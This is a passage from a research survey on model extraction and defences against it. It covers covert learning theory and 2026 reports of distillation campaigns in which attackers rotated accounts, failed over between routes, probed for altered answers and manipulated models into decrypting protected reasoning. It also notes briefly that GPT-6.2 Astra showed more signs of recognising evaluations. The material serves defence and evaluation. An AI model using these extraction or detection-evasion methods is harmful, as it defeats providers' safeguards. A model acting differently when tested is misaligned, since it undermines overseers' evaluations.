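A provider might hope to do better with a model that is hard to learn from random examples. If a detector could force every user to send only ordinary-looking random inputs, no efficient attacker could learn such a model, and customers would still get correct answers. The known algorithms that learn by choosing their queries seemed to fit this plan, because their queries follow patterns. Canetti and Karchmer (2021) wrote in *Covert Learning* that, as far as they knew, anyone who watched one of these algorithms at work could learn the function too.

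They asked whether a learner could hide what it was doing. In their main example, a biologist works in a lab where anyone can watch the experiments, and wants to keep the observers from learning anything from them. They also apply the idea to model stealing, where the observer is the provider's detector. A covert learning algorithm has to meet two conditions:

- With high probability, it finds a model nearly as good as the best one of the chosen type.
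- A simulator that sees only random examples can produce a record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real one.

The simulator never chooses a query in order to learn anything. If its record looks the same as the attacker's, no detector can efficiently distinguish the attacker from a user who sends random inputs.

The method is easiest to follow for a parity function, which has a secret string of bits $k$. Given an input $x$, it returns 1 if an odd number of the positions where $k$ has a 1 also have a 1 in $x$, and 0 otherwise. To read the seventh bit of $k$, an attacker could send an input with a single 1 in the seventh position, but such a query would be conspicuous. Canetti and Karchmer mask it instead. The attacker sends $n$ random inputs, which form the columns of a matrix $X$, and records the answers $y$. To ask the real question $q$, the attacker then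 sends

$$\hat{q} = Xs \oplus e \oplus q,$$

where $\oplus$ adds bits without carrying. The secret string $s$ selects a few of the random inputs to add together, and $e$ flips a few bits at random. Parity answers add up in the same way as the inputs do, so the attacker can subtract the recorded answers for the selected inputs from the answer to $\hat{q}$. What remains is the answer to $q$, with some errors.

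The disguise depends on the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem. Nobody knows an efficient way to distinguish $Xs \oplus e$ from a random string, even when given $X$. Some encryption schemes also rely on the assumption that no such method exists. If the assumption is true, no efficient detector can distinguish the masked queries from random ones, even if its designer has read the paper.

Canetti and Karchmer prove that covert learning is possible for noisy parity functions if the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem is hard at a low noise level. They prove the same for polynomial-size decision trees under the stronger assumption that LPN stays hard even for algorithms allowed far more than polynomial time. The decision-tree theorem lets the observer choose the model being learned, which fits the case of a provider who already knows the model.

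In later work, Karchmer applied this to "observational" defences, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a user's queries. He calls a defence complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can copy the model. For models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, he proves that no efficient observational defence can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness, unless the stronger LPN assumption is false. The attack doesn't need to know how the particular detector works.

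### What the theorems leave open

Canetti and Karchmer's theorems assume that ordinary inputs are uniformly random strings of bits. Real customers send photographs or sentences, and a detector would easily flag random bits among them. Karchmer extended the method to certain distributions in which each feature varies independently, but only for functions that depend on very few features. This extension does not cover photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

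The number of queries is another obstacle. In the parity method with $n = 10{,}000$, where $k$, $s$ and $e$ each contain about 100 ones, the errors nearly cancel the signal, so a decoded answer is right only about 50.9% of the time. By a standard bound, reading 100 bits of $k$ with 99% confidence takes about 57,000 rounds. Each round sends 10,000 new random inputs, for a total of about 570 million queries. Other choices could reduce this, but a method can be efficient in theory and still need more queries than an attacker could realistically make. A provider that cannot recognise this attacker could still stop the attack by limiting the number of queries.

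The theorems also don't show that attackers can secretly copy neural networks in general. The decision-tree method can be run against any function from bits to two classes, including one computed by a neural network, but the copy's accuracy is guaranteed only relative to that of the best small decision tree. If no such tree imitates the network well, the copy may be useless. In *Model Extraction from Neural Networks*, Schneier describes an attack by Shamir and others that recovers a network's weights in polynomial time, and calls it much more theoretical than practical. The attack depends on specific queries, which an attacker able to extract the weights may not be able to hide.

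Progress on covert learning has been slow since 2021. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) reports few new algorithms and suggests that the reason may be the demanding definition and the need for unproven hardness assumptions. The original model can't avoid these assumptions, because if random examples were enough to learn efficiently, an attacker could send random queries and there would be nothing to hide. The paper avoids them by changing the model, mostly for learners who use quantum data, so its results don't extend the attack to neural networks.

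Karchmer's theorem also doesn't cover defences that change the answers. Canetti and Karchmer study a related case in which the observer tampers with answers. The learner mixes in test questions whose answers it can check, and the observer can't tell which ones they are. The learner can therefore detect tampering and stop. This protects a learner such as a biologist from false results, but an attacker who stops still has no copy of the model.

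### Guarantees that defences claim

Some defences come with their own theorems, whose value depends largely on which attackers they cover. QUEEN, which reverses the attacker's gradient, has a theorem about any function that an attacker might use to restore altered scores. This theorem and a similar inequality for ModelGuard cover a very wide range of attackers, but neither limits how accurate the attackers' copies can be.

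Chen and colleagues also relate a copy's error to the number of honest answers the attacker received in QUEEN's sensitive regions, the areas near the centre of each class. Their theorem assumes that the copy trains only on those honest answers, but in their experiments attackers also learned a great deal from the labels in altered answers. QUEEN also keeps a separate count for each user, so an attacker with ten accounts can collect up to ten times as many honest answers as an attacker with one.

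*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) treats the contest as one side minimising and the other maximising, and weighs the usefulness of the service against the attacker's gain. Its theorem assumes the attacker builds the copy by risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the collected answers. It does not cover an attacker who first repairs the answers or adds data from elsewhere. The paper leaves theoretical bounds on the trade-off for different loss functions to future work.

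The proof-of-work defence leaves every answer intact, so Dziedzic and colleagues claim only that it makes extraction take more computation, not that it makes extraction impossible. Their own experiments showed that it adds hardly any computation for an attacker with suitable images.

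## What AI companies and governments report about attackers who adapt

Real-world attackers often discover a defence only when something stops working, such as an account or a type of request. In 2026, AI companies and US agencies described attackers who changed their methods when this happened. These companies and agencies call model stealing "distillation" or "adversarial distillation".

### Replacing banned accounts

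OpenAI told a US House committee on 12 February that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade its detection systems, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. A day later, Google disclosed a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning.

Anthropic published a fuller account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. The company accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the three developers used services that resell it. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Just Security reports that this happened within hours. An attacker can replace accounts without knowing how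 the detector works, so this tactic puts them at the second level of the scale used earlier, aware that some defence exists.

One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with unrelated customer requests to make detection harder. Researchers have tested this kind of mixing, but they assumed that the attacker had to send and pay for every unrelated query. A reseller already gets ordinary queries from its other customers, who presumably pay for them.

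The attackers also tried to get the reasoning that providers withhold. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades in reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) adds in *Adversarial Distillation* that attackers may ask for the reasoning behind the grades. A provider can degrade that reasoning but has little room to degrade the grade itself, for the same reason that it can't safely change a classifier's top label.

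Attackers sometimes changed tactics for reasons other than a defence. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, as any customer who wanted the best model might do.

Anthropic later accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions over six weeks, CyberScoop reported.

### Altering answers for attackers who check them

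In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse six developers (the four above plus StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

Two of the tactics they describe respond directly to defences. The first is automated failover, which switches traffic to another route when a provider blocks the current one. The routes include the provider's own API, cloud companies and resellers. The second is the use of "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", meaning that the attackers check whether a provider has tampered with the answers.

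In the same summary, the agencies advise American companies that suspect extraction to "subtly alter responses", a kind of countermeasure that the agencies say these attackers already look for.

The advice still has a rationale. A blocked attacker knows at once that the provider has noticed, and can then use failover to get around the block easily. Slightly worse answers are harder to notice, so the attacker may keep collecting bad training data. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggestions in more detail. When providers suspect a campaign, they can limit the depth of the reasoning, vary the paths to correct answers, make the style inconsistent, or switch the account to a weaker model without notice. Once they have confirmed an attack, they can also alter the responses without notice.

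How long these measures stay hidden depends on the size of the change. Suppose the normal model solves 90% of a set of problems with known answers and the weaker one solves 70%. An attacker who slips 100 such problems into the traffic would expect about 90 correct answers from the normal model and would almost never see fewer than 80, so a score near 70 would reveal the switch. If accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%, the attacker would need around 2,000 problems to see the difference clearly. That is a small part of a campaign of millions of requests, but a provider that switches models only for some requests would be harder to catch.

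Altered reasoning that still ends in the right answer would pass this check. To detect it, the attacker would have to measure how much a trial model learns from the answers, as in the reweighting attack on anti-distillation. The agencies' summary doesn't explain how the real checks work or whether they have ever exposed a countermeasure.

Secret changes also affect honest customers whom a provider wrongly suspects. If a service with a million honest accounts misjudges one in a thousand, 1,000 customers get worse answers without knowing why, whereas blocked customers can at least complain.

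The agencies' advisory is public, so attackers can read the warning signs too. According to Help Net Security, these include round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and coordinated behaviour across accounts. An attacker could restrict each account to eight hours a day, but would then need three times as many accounts to keep the same total volume at the same hourly rate per account. The published list may therefore still raise attackers' costs. However, in *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), released a week before Help Net Security's article, RAND argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse.

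### Forwarded customers and hidden reasoning

In another report on misuse, published in September, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding some requests from customers of its chatbot Kimi to Claude, presenting the answers as Kimi's own, and keeping some of these conversations for training (Xakep, *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI*, 2026). In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

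If the accusation is true, these requests are unusually hard to recognise by their content, because real people wrote them for ordinary purposes. The theoretical argument that no detector can stop extraction applies when the queries look honest, and forwarded requests come close to that. Moonshot may have had another motive, such as giving its customers better answers, but the requests would be just as hard to detect.

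Anthropic also reports that Moonshot saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and got Claude to turn it back into readable text in new sessions. Providers encrypt the reasoning and send it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. The provider then doesn't have to store it, and the customer can't read it.

On 30 September, OpenAI described similar attempts in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. The key stayed secret, as Kerckhoffs's standard requires, but the attackers had found a way to make the provider's own system use it for them.

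The campaign began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with a particular extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then found related prompts from a group of over 15,000 users and had stopped the activity completely by 28 July. Tom's Hardware notes that the requests were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI neither gave a success rate nor named the models involved.

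Independent researchers had found related weaknesses. They tested systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, reported the problem privately, and published *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* in August, after the companies' changes had stopped the original attacks. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses. The campaign against OpenAI had begun more than a month before the paper appeared, so the attackers did not need the paper to find a method.

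The table sets out the average traffic per account in the four cases for which both numbers are available.

| Reported activity | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported by Anthropic | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 | Not given |
| Alibaba, reported by Anthropic | 28.8 million | 25,000 | About 1,150 | Six weeks |
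| Requests relayed by Moonshot, reported by Anthropic | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 | Ten days |
| July peak, reported by OpenAI | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 | Two days |

At the averages in the last two rows, many accounts would never reach the roughly 100 queries that PRADA and VarDetect need. But OpenAI counted only requests that matched its pattern, and the same users may have sent many others.

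The companies appear to have caught these campaigns largely by other means. Anthropic mentions shared payment methods, coordinated timing, internet addresses and request metadata, none of which the academic detectors use. Attackers can adapt to these checks too. The agencies report that some resellers automatically obscure information about the user, which would hide part of this evidence.

### OpenAI's test with automated attackers

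OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, is the only one of these disclosures that gives a figure for how well a defence resists attackers who adapt. OpenAI tested whether attackers could recover protected reasoning that a model had generated for an earlier prompt. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new safeguards. In a second test, the attackers tried to recover the reasoning for the current prompt, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

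OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that six different models generated the attacks and adjusted them to the system's responses. OpenAI trained the new model to recognise extraction attempts and added classifiers that inspect inputs and outputs. It also tied each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed, and older models with weaker protection can no longer read it.

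These are large improvements, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the embarrassing 54.0% figure. The researchers who reported the earlier weakness had found that their attacks no longer worked after the summer's fixes. But OpenAI's automated attackers still got reasoning out of GPT-6 Astra, a later model than the GPT-5.6 Sol in the researchers' study, more than half the time. A patch that stops a known attack may do little against an attacker who keeps trying new ones, though it isn't clear how many of the summer's fixes the "original safeguards" included.

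If the percentages are success rates per attempt, they show how many attempts an attacker needs. Recovering reasoning from an earlier prompt used to take about two attempts and now takes about 500. For the current prompt, the number has risen from about four to about 110. An informed attacker would use whichever route was easier, so the attempts needed have risen from about two to about 110. That is an increase of about 60 times, while the first test alone suggests 270 times. Collecting 100,000 reasoning traces would take around 11 million attempts, fewer than the interactions that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. But that many attempts would give OpenAI's other systems many chances to detect the attack, and the test measured only whether the attacks recovered the reasoning.

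An average can also hide how well the strongest attacker did. If OpenAI gave the six attacking models equal weight, the best of them could have succeeded up to 1.2% of the time in the first test and 5.4% in the second.

The automated attackers responded to the defence, but an attacker can do that by trial and error without knowing how the safeguards work. Neither OKdiario nor Asianet Newsable reports whether the attackers knew this, how many attempts they made, or what counted as a success. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on distillation safeguards in the models' system card, the technical document released with them, so the card may answer some of these questions.

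Mowshowitz also reports, citing the card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test might refuse extraction attempts more readily than it would in ordinary use. Tying the reasoning to its conversation does not depend on whether the model recognises a test, so that part of the defence should still work in ordinary use. OpenAI tested its own product internally, and the result would be more convincing if an outside team that knew the safeguards reproduced it.

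### Disputed attribution

Showing that someone is using these methods is easier than showing who is. Independent researchers demonstrated that protected reasoning could leak, and several companies describe similar networks of accounts. But the accusations against particular developers mostly rely on records that outsiders can't inspect.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in the attributions it made in February. It traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but its post doesn't include the underlying data. OpenAI is more cautious about the July campaign. It says the operators may not have been a single actor, and it attributes only a core cluster to "individuals associated with Moonshot AI". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company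 offered no hard evidence for this attribution.

The government advisory also has problems. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period ended and months after R1 came out. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of this, but the advisory doesn't mention them. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and use.

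Moonshot denied in July that its model Kimi K3 was the product of distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial predates the September reports, so it doesn't address their details. China has rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

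Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to train Kimi K3, released on 16 July. The surge that OpenAI describes came later, on 24 and 25 July, so only the low-volume activity earlier in the month could have contributed to the released model, unless there were other campaigns that OpenAI did not report.

The researchers who studied leaked reasoning also looked for signs of copying. They gave several open models 90 questions, each with the first few words of a proprietary model's hidden reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, the continuations from Moonshot's Kimi K3 closely resembled the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol for some prompts. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such resemblance to the Claude model. The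 Kimi result is the best public evidence against Moonshot that doesn't come from a competitor or a government, but the researchers state that it "cannot causally establish distillation". The test works like an ownership test with very few innocent models for comparison, so its rate of false alarms is unknown. The DeepSeek result doesn't clear that company either, because a model trained on another model's final answers might not reproduce its hidden reasoning.

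Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake in the outcome because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also uses its February post to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Meta, which releases open models, benefits from a more relaxed view, and its head, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended distillation as an important principle of open-source development. Lawsuits might force the accusers to show their evidence, but a Chinese specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) said that American companies had chosen to lobby instead because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

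### What the copies gained

These counts include only campaigns that somebody noticed, so the attackers who adapt best are the least likely to appear in them. OpenAI says it acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, with a marked increase over the summer, but an increase can reflect better detection as well as more attacks. Some attackers may avoid the provider's query detectors and account limits by sending no queries themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

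None of the reports measures how good a stolen copy was. The number of requests is a poor substitute, since in one benchmark described earlier a copy trained on 10,000 answers was no more accurate than one trained on 100. A proper measurement would compare an accused company's model with the same model trained without the disputed data, which only that company could do.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a laboratory study of what a copied model gains from training on the original's exact reasoning. Its researchers trained two versions of the same pretrained student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from what users normally see, namely the final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools. The other also learned from the exact reasoning traces.

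After supervised training, the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. According to OKdiario, the student with the traces then led only with the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit how much cyberattack capability a copy acquires.

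The study only partly supports that conclusion. A defence that looked effective after the first stage of training mattered less after reinforcement learning, as with the damaged text that Javaheri and colleagues tested. An attacker who can no longer extract hidden reasoning from GPT-6.2 Astra can still collect the responses, summaries and tool use that trained the other student.

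## How often defences face informed attackers, and why so seldom

For evasion defences, Tramèr and colleagues reported that adaptive tests had gone from rare to almost universal in three years. No comparable count is available for model stealing. The closest evidence is in two reviews by overlapping teams. In their survey, written in 2022 and published in 2023, Oliynyk and colleagues noted that adaptive attackers were widely studied in evasion but "not yet widely considered in model stealing". As an example worth trying, they suggested that a thief facing a watermark that plants wrong answers, such as DAWN, could use methods for cleaning deliberately poisoned training data.

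The survey also includes a grid showing which defence stopped which attack. For query detectors and ownership tests, the grid has 14 attacks and 12 defences, and about three-quarters of the 168 cells are empty.

Some of the filled cells record adaptive attacks. PRADA stopped the attacks of its time but failed against newer ones, some of them developed specifically to counter it. A 2019 defence adds noise to answers near the decision boundary so that an attacker can't tell which side an input is on. Yan and colleagues broke it in 2021 by sending the target many duplicate queries, then built a replacement that adds more noise when a monitor suspects an attack.

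Oliynyk and colleagues observed that nobody had broken any of the detectors published after the early ones, but this may be because no outside team had tried. Every result the grid lists for SEAT and VarDetect comes from the paper that introduced the detector, and the same is true of about nine in ten of the successes across the whole grid.

### Forty-seven papers on attacks

In the second review, from 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues examined how researchers design attacks. Only a small fraction of the 47 papers they reviewed on stealing image classifiers stated a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. The reviewers had to infer most of the others from the experiments. In some papers that did state one, the experiments didn't follow it. Even the review's own scheme for what an attacker may know leaves out the defence, as noted earlier.

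These papers are about attacks, so they contain little direct evidence of how designers test defences. They matter because designers usually take their test attacks from this literature, most of which assumes a weak attacker. An attack that works with little knowledge is more alarming, so its inventors have a reason to assume the attacker knows as little as possible. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that attacks that use more knowledge give a better estimate of the worst case when testing a defence. They call for guidelines on evaluating defences, modelled on those for evasion attacks, where adaptive testing is a "de facto standard".

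Defences were still seldom tested against informed attackers in October 2026. Liu and colleagues knew of no earlier benchmark for language models that combined matched comparisons of attacks with adaptive attacks that went as far as training a copy. They tried adaptive attacks on only three of the ten defences in their own benchmark.

### Thirteen defences and who attacked them

Individual papers give a less bleak picture. The table lists thirteen defences from earlier sections, with an adaptive attack for each where there is one. The last column shows the attacker's knowledge of the defence, judged from what the attack uses because few papers state it explicitly.

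| Defence | Who tried an adaptive attack | What the attacker knew about the defence |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA (2018) | Its designers, by calculation only | Method and threshold |
| DAWN (2019) | Lukas and colleagues (2021) | Method, not the key |
| MAD (2020) | Tang and colleagues (2024) | Method |
| VarDetect (2021) | Its designers | Method and trained encoder |
| Proof of work (2022) | Its designers | Method in one attack, exact costs in another |
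| ModelGuard (2024) | Its designers | Method, plus the neighbourhood of each clean answer |
| QUEEN (2024) | Its designers | Method |
| Green-list watermark as an ownership test (2024) | Pan and colleagues (2025) | Part of the method, not the key |
| Antidistillation sampling (2025) | Allouah and colleagues (2026) | That the texts may be damaged |
| DOGe (2025) | None found | – |
| Trace rewriting (2026) | Its designers | That the texts may be damaged |
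| ADAGE (2026) | Its designers | Method and the map of communities |
| MMD detector (2026) | Its designers | Method |

Twelve of the thirteen defences in the table have faced some kind of adaptive attack. The proportion would probably be lower in a random sample of the literature, since these defences are among the better-known ones, and several appear in earlier sections because someone had attacked them.

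For eight of the defences in the table, the designers ran the attack themselves. Five of those eight date from 2024 or later, which suggests that the practice is spreading. For the other four, a different team ran the attack in a later year, so a provider who adopted one of them on publication would have had to wait to learn how well it withstood an informed attacker.

The attacks also vary greatly in effort. PRADA reports only a calculation, while ModelGuard implements and runs a new attack, yet both count as "an adaptive attack" in the table. It is more accurate to call the testing uneven than neglected, and teams with no stake in the defence do too little of it.

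### Each attempt needs another copy

The reviews and benchmarks document several obstacles to better testing. These obstacles may explain why designers skip adaptive attacks, but that is mostly inference, because the papers don't include designers' own explanations of their choices.

The most obvious obstacle is that every new attempt takes another trained substitute, and the numbers multiply quickly. If a study crosses every condition with every other, it needs

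$$\text{copies} = \text{attacks} \times \text{defences} \times \text{treatments} \times \text{budgets} \times \text{repeats}.$$

The October 2026 benchmark has six extraction attacks, six defences that alter answers, three treatments of the text (as received, paraphrased, or translated and back) and three query budgets. Testing every combination once would require training 324 copies, each a language model with billions of parameters. In the adaptive experiment, the researchers trained nine copies on protected answers, all with the same extraction attack and query budget.

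Even with smaller models, testing a defence can mean training many substitutes. Oliynyk and colleagues ran 180 attack configurations against each of three undefended image classifiers, which took 540 substitutes. Repeating the study with one defence at three strengths would take another 1,620, not counting any attacks adapted to the defence.

Few papers test defences thoroughly because doing so takes a lot of resources, but that is a poor excuse for omitting the simplest tests. Discarding altered scores and keeping the top label takes one extra training run per target, as does deleting repetitive text before training. Both methods worked against published defences.

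### No agreed definition of a broken defence

An adaptive attacker needs a measure of success to optimise, and papers use several. Of the 44 attack papers that Oliynyk and colleagues compared, 26 reported only accuracy, six reported only fidelity and 12 reported both. Some papers use a third measure, transferability, which is the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that also fool the target model.

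Transferability is especially hard to compare because it depends on how far the attacker may alter each image. That limit ranges from 0.01 to 0.90 across the 12 papers for which Oliynyk and colleagues collected it. Research on evasion avoided most such disputes by settling on a few standard limits. In model stealing, a team that raises a stolen copy's accuracy from 50% to 60% may have to argue about whether the defence has failed, particularly if fidelity barely changed.

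Defences also have different aims. Liu and colleagues measure each family of defences separately and decline to combine the results into one score. An attack designed against one family is often useless against another. For instance, paraphrasing may weaken a watermark, but it does not help an attacker whose account a detector has already blocked.

So there can't be a single adaptive attack that every designer is expected to run. Evasion research had the same difficulty with unusual defences, but its attackers all wanted a misclassified input, so methods such as averaging over random choices could be reused across papers. This difference has probably slowed adaptive testing of extraction defences, though that is an inference.

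### Results that don't fit together

A shared benchmark would let one team build on another's attacks. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues asked for one with common datasets, trained models and open-source code, citing a recent initiative on adversarial examples as a template. Two years later, Zhao and colleagues still described the range of defences as "fragmented and complex".

The 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues shows that little of the existing work can be compared. They consider two attacks comparable only if the attackers have the same knowledge, and a quarter of the 24 combinations of knowledge in their scheme have no papers. The most studied combination, with label-only answers, unrelated images and a different architecture, has at most 11.

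Only seven of the 47 papers report whether the target was trained from scratch or started from a pre-trained model, and only 18 report this for the substitute. This matters when testing a defence, because the entangled watermark survived in one case and not in the other. If a paper doesn't report the starting point, a later team can't tell which case the paper tested.

For language models, the new benchmark supplies part of what was missing, including public code. It is too early to tell whether designers will use it. Those who do might run its two fixed rewriting attacks instead of thinking about their particular defence.

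### Designers who test their own work

In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues warn that a test's outcome probably depends on who runs it. People know their own method best, including which settings matter, and may put more effort into it. A defence's designer will tune it carefully and run the attack with its published settings, while an attack's designer may do the reverse. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore call for independent assessments.

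This can distort the record even when everyone acts in good faith. If a designer runs three adaptive attacks and all three fail, the defence may be strong or the attacks may be poor. The designer has little reason to spend another month finding out which, while a rival who wants to publish a break has a strong incentive to continue.

The published record may also understate how often defences have faced informed attackers. Another team may try to break a defence, fail and publish nothing, because journals and conferences rarely welcome negative results. Oliynyk and colleagues urge researchers to report such results, especially from tests of defences, and ask conference organisers to encourage it. If many failed attacks have gone unpublished, some defences may be better than their reputation.

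### Attacks on live services

Researchers have another reason for caution when the target is a commercial product. In the 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues write that the law protects models as trade secrets, and that an owner cannot legally protect a model once it has leaked. An experiment that steals a model could therefore destroy the property it was meant to help protect. Publishing the attack code may also help criminals.

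Experiments on live services are difficult in any case. The provider can change the model partway through, and outsiders who don't know the model's original task may be unable to measure the copy's accuracy on it. A defence makes the results harder to interpret, because a researcher who gets a bad copy can't tell whether the provider altered the answers or the attack was weak. Oliynyk and colleagues still highly recommend trying new attacks on real services, provided that the setup stays fixed, because actual thieves face these conditions.

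These difficulties help explain why so little independent evidence exists about the defences companies use, but not why there are gaps in the academic record. A researcher who proposes a defence can train a target, protect it and attack it without accessing anyone else's system, as researchers did in nearly all the studies in the table.

### Whether informed attackers are realistic

Some designers may leave out informed attackers because they consider them unrealistic. This view has respectable support in research on evasion. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined the gap between research and practice in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real-world attack.

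*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the point to software that looks for intruders in network traffic. A real intruder has no access to the model's gradients, and the system isn't built for outsiders to query. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks are burdensome there and bring little benefit. By the same reasoning, a provider worried about model theft should prepare for the crude methods thieves use, and a designer shouldn't have to defeat a hypothetical thief who has read the source code.

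The argument is partly right for extraction, and it applies to an attacker's resources as well as knowledge. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of practitioners in which outsiders could not query most deployed models at all, and some models allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. Attacks that use no real images often need millions of queries. Few providers are exposed to such attacks, so a defence that stops only these helps few of them, and one that fails only against these may still be useful.

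But the comparison with gradients is misleading in other ways. Learning that a provider alters its scores is much easier than getting the target's parameters. A company that sells access to a model, unlike the operator of an intrusion detector, invites outsiders to query it. The adaptive attacks that did the most damage to published defences were also often crude. An attacker can discard the scores or open more accounts without ever computing a gradient on the target.

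A lack of recorded cases is also weak evidence that informed attackers are rare, because the provider's records don't show whether an attacker cleaned the text or compared several training methods.

Asokan's slides, *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, list "adaptive adversaries" as sloppy language, along with "adversarial attacks". He comments that no attacks are benign, and for "adaptive adversaries" he refers to Kerckhoffs's principle. He seems to mean that "adaptive" is redundant because an adversary should already be assumed to know the method. He agrees with the critics that researchers often use the wrong adversary models, and asks for models that the whole field accepts. He proposes specifying systematically what the attacker can see and do, which is compatible with realistic limits on queries and data.

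The practical reply to the realism objection is the reasoning behind Kerckhoffs's principle, that methods become known. Attackers can also find out by experiment. Take a two-class service that normally gives the same answer every time to the same input, and suppose that a defence makes each answer wrong with a probability of 10%, drawn afresh for every query. Two answers to one input then differ with probability

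$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18.$$

An attacker who sends 25 inputs twice has a chance of $1 - 0.82^{25}$, or about 99%, of seeing at least one disagreement. These 50 queries are enough to reveal that something is altering the answers, and the share of disagreements shows roughly how often. A tool like D-DAE can then help to identify the defence. The companies that US agencies accuse of large-scale copying reportedly already check for countermeasures.

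Probing has limits, because the 25 pairs will all agree if the provider uses a secret key to fix the noise for each input. An attacker who has the key is much less realistic than one who knows the method. Giving a test attacker the key can still be worthwhile, because if the defence fails only then, the provider learns that its protection depends on keeping the key secret.

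## How to test an extraction defence against an attacker who knows it

There is no standard procedure for testing defences against extraction, but published advice covers most of what one would need. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend how to design and report attacks, Libon and colleagues propose a way to specify the attacker for language models, and the evasion guidelines by Carlini and colleagues cover attackers who know the defence. The table combines this advice into one procedure. Steps marked "Inferred" go beyond the published advice on extraction.

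| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| State the attacker's goal and knowledge | Oliynyk and colleagues recommend this; including knowledge of the defence comes from the evasion guidelines |
| Fix the budget in queries, money and computing | Oliynyk and colleagues and Libon and colleagues recommend stating the query budget; a stated computing budget is inferred |
| Measure an attack on the undefended target and a model built without the target | Liu and colleagues measure the undefended attack; always requiring the model built without the target is inferred |
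| List the assumptions on which the defence depends | Inferred from how Tramèr and colleagues broke evasion defences |
| Design an attack on each assumption | Libon and colleagues and Allouah and colleagues call for adaptive attacks; one attack per assumption is inferred |
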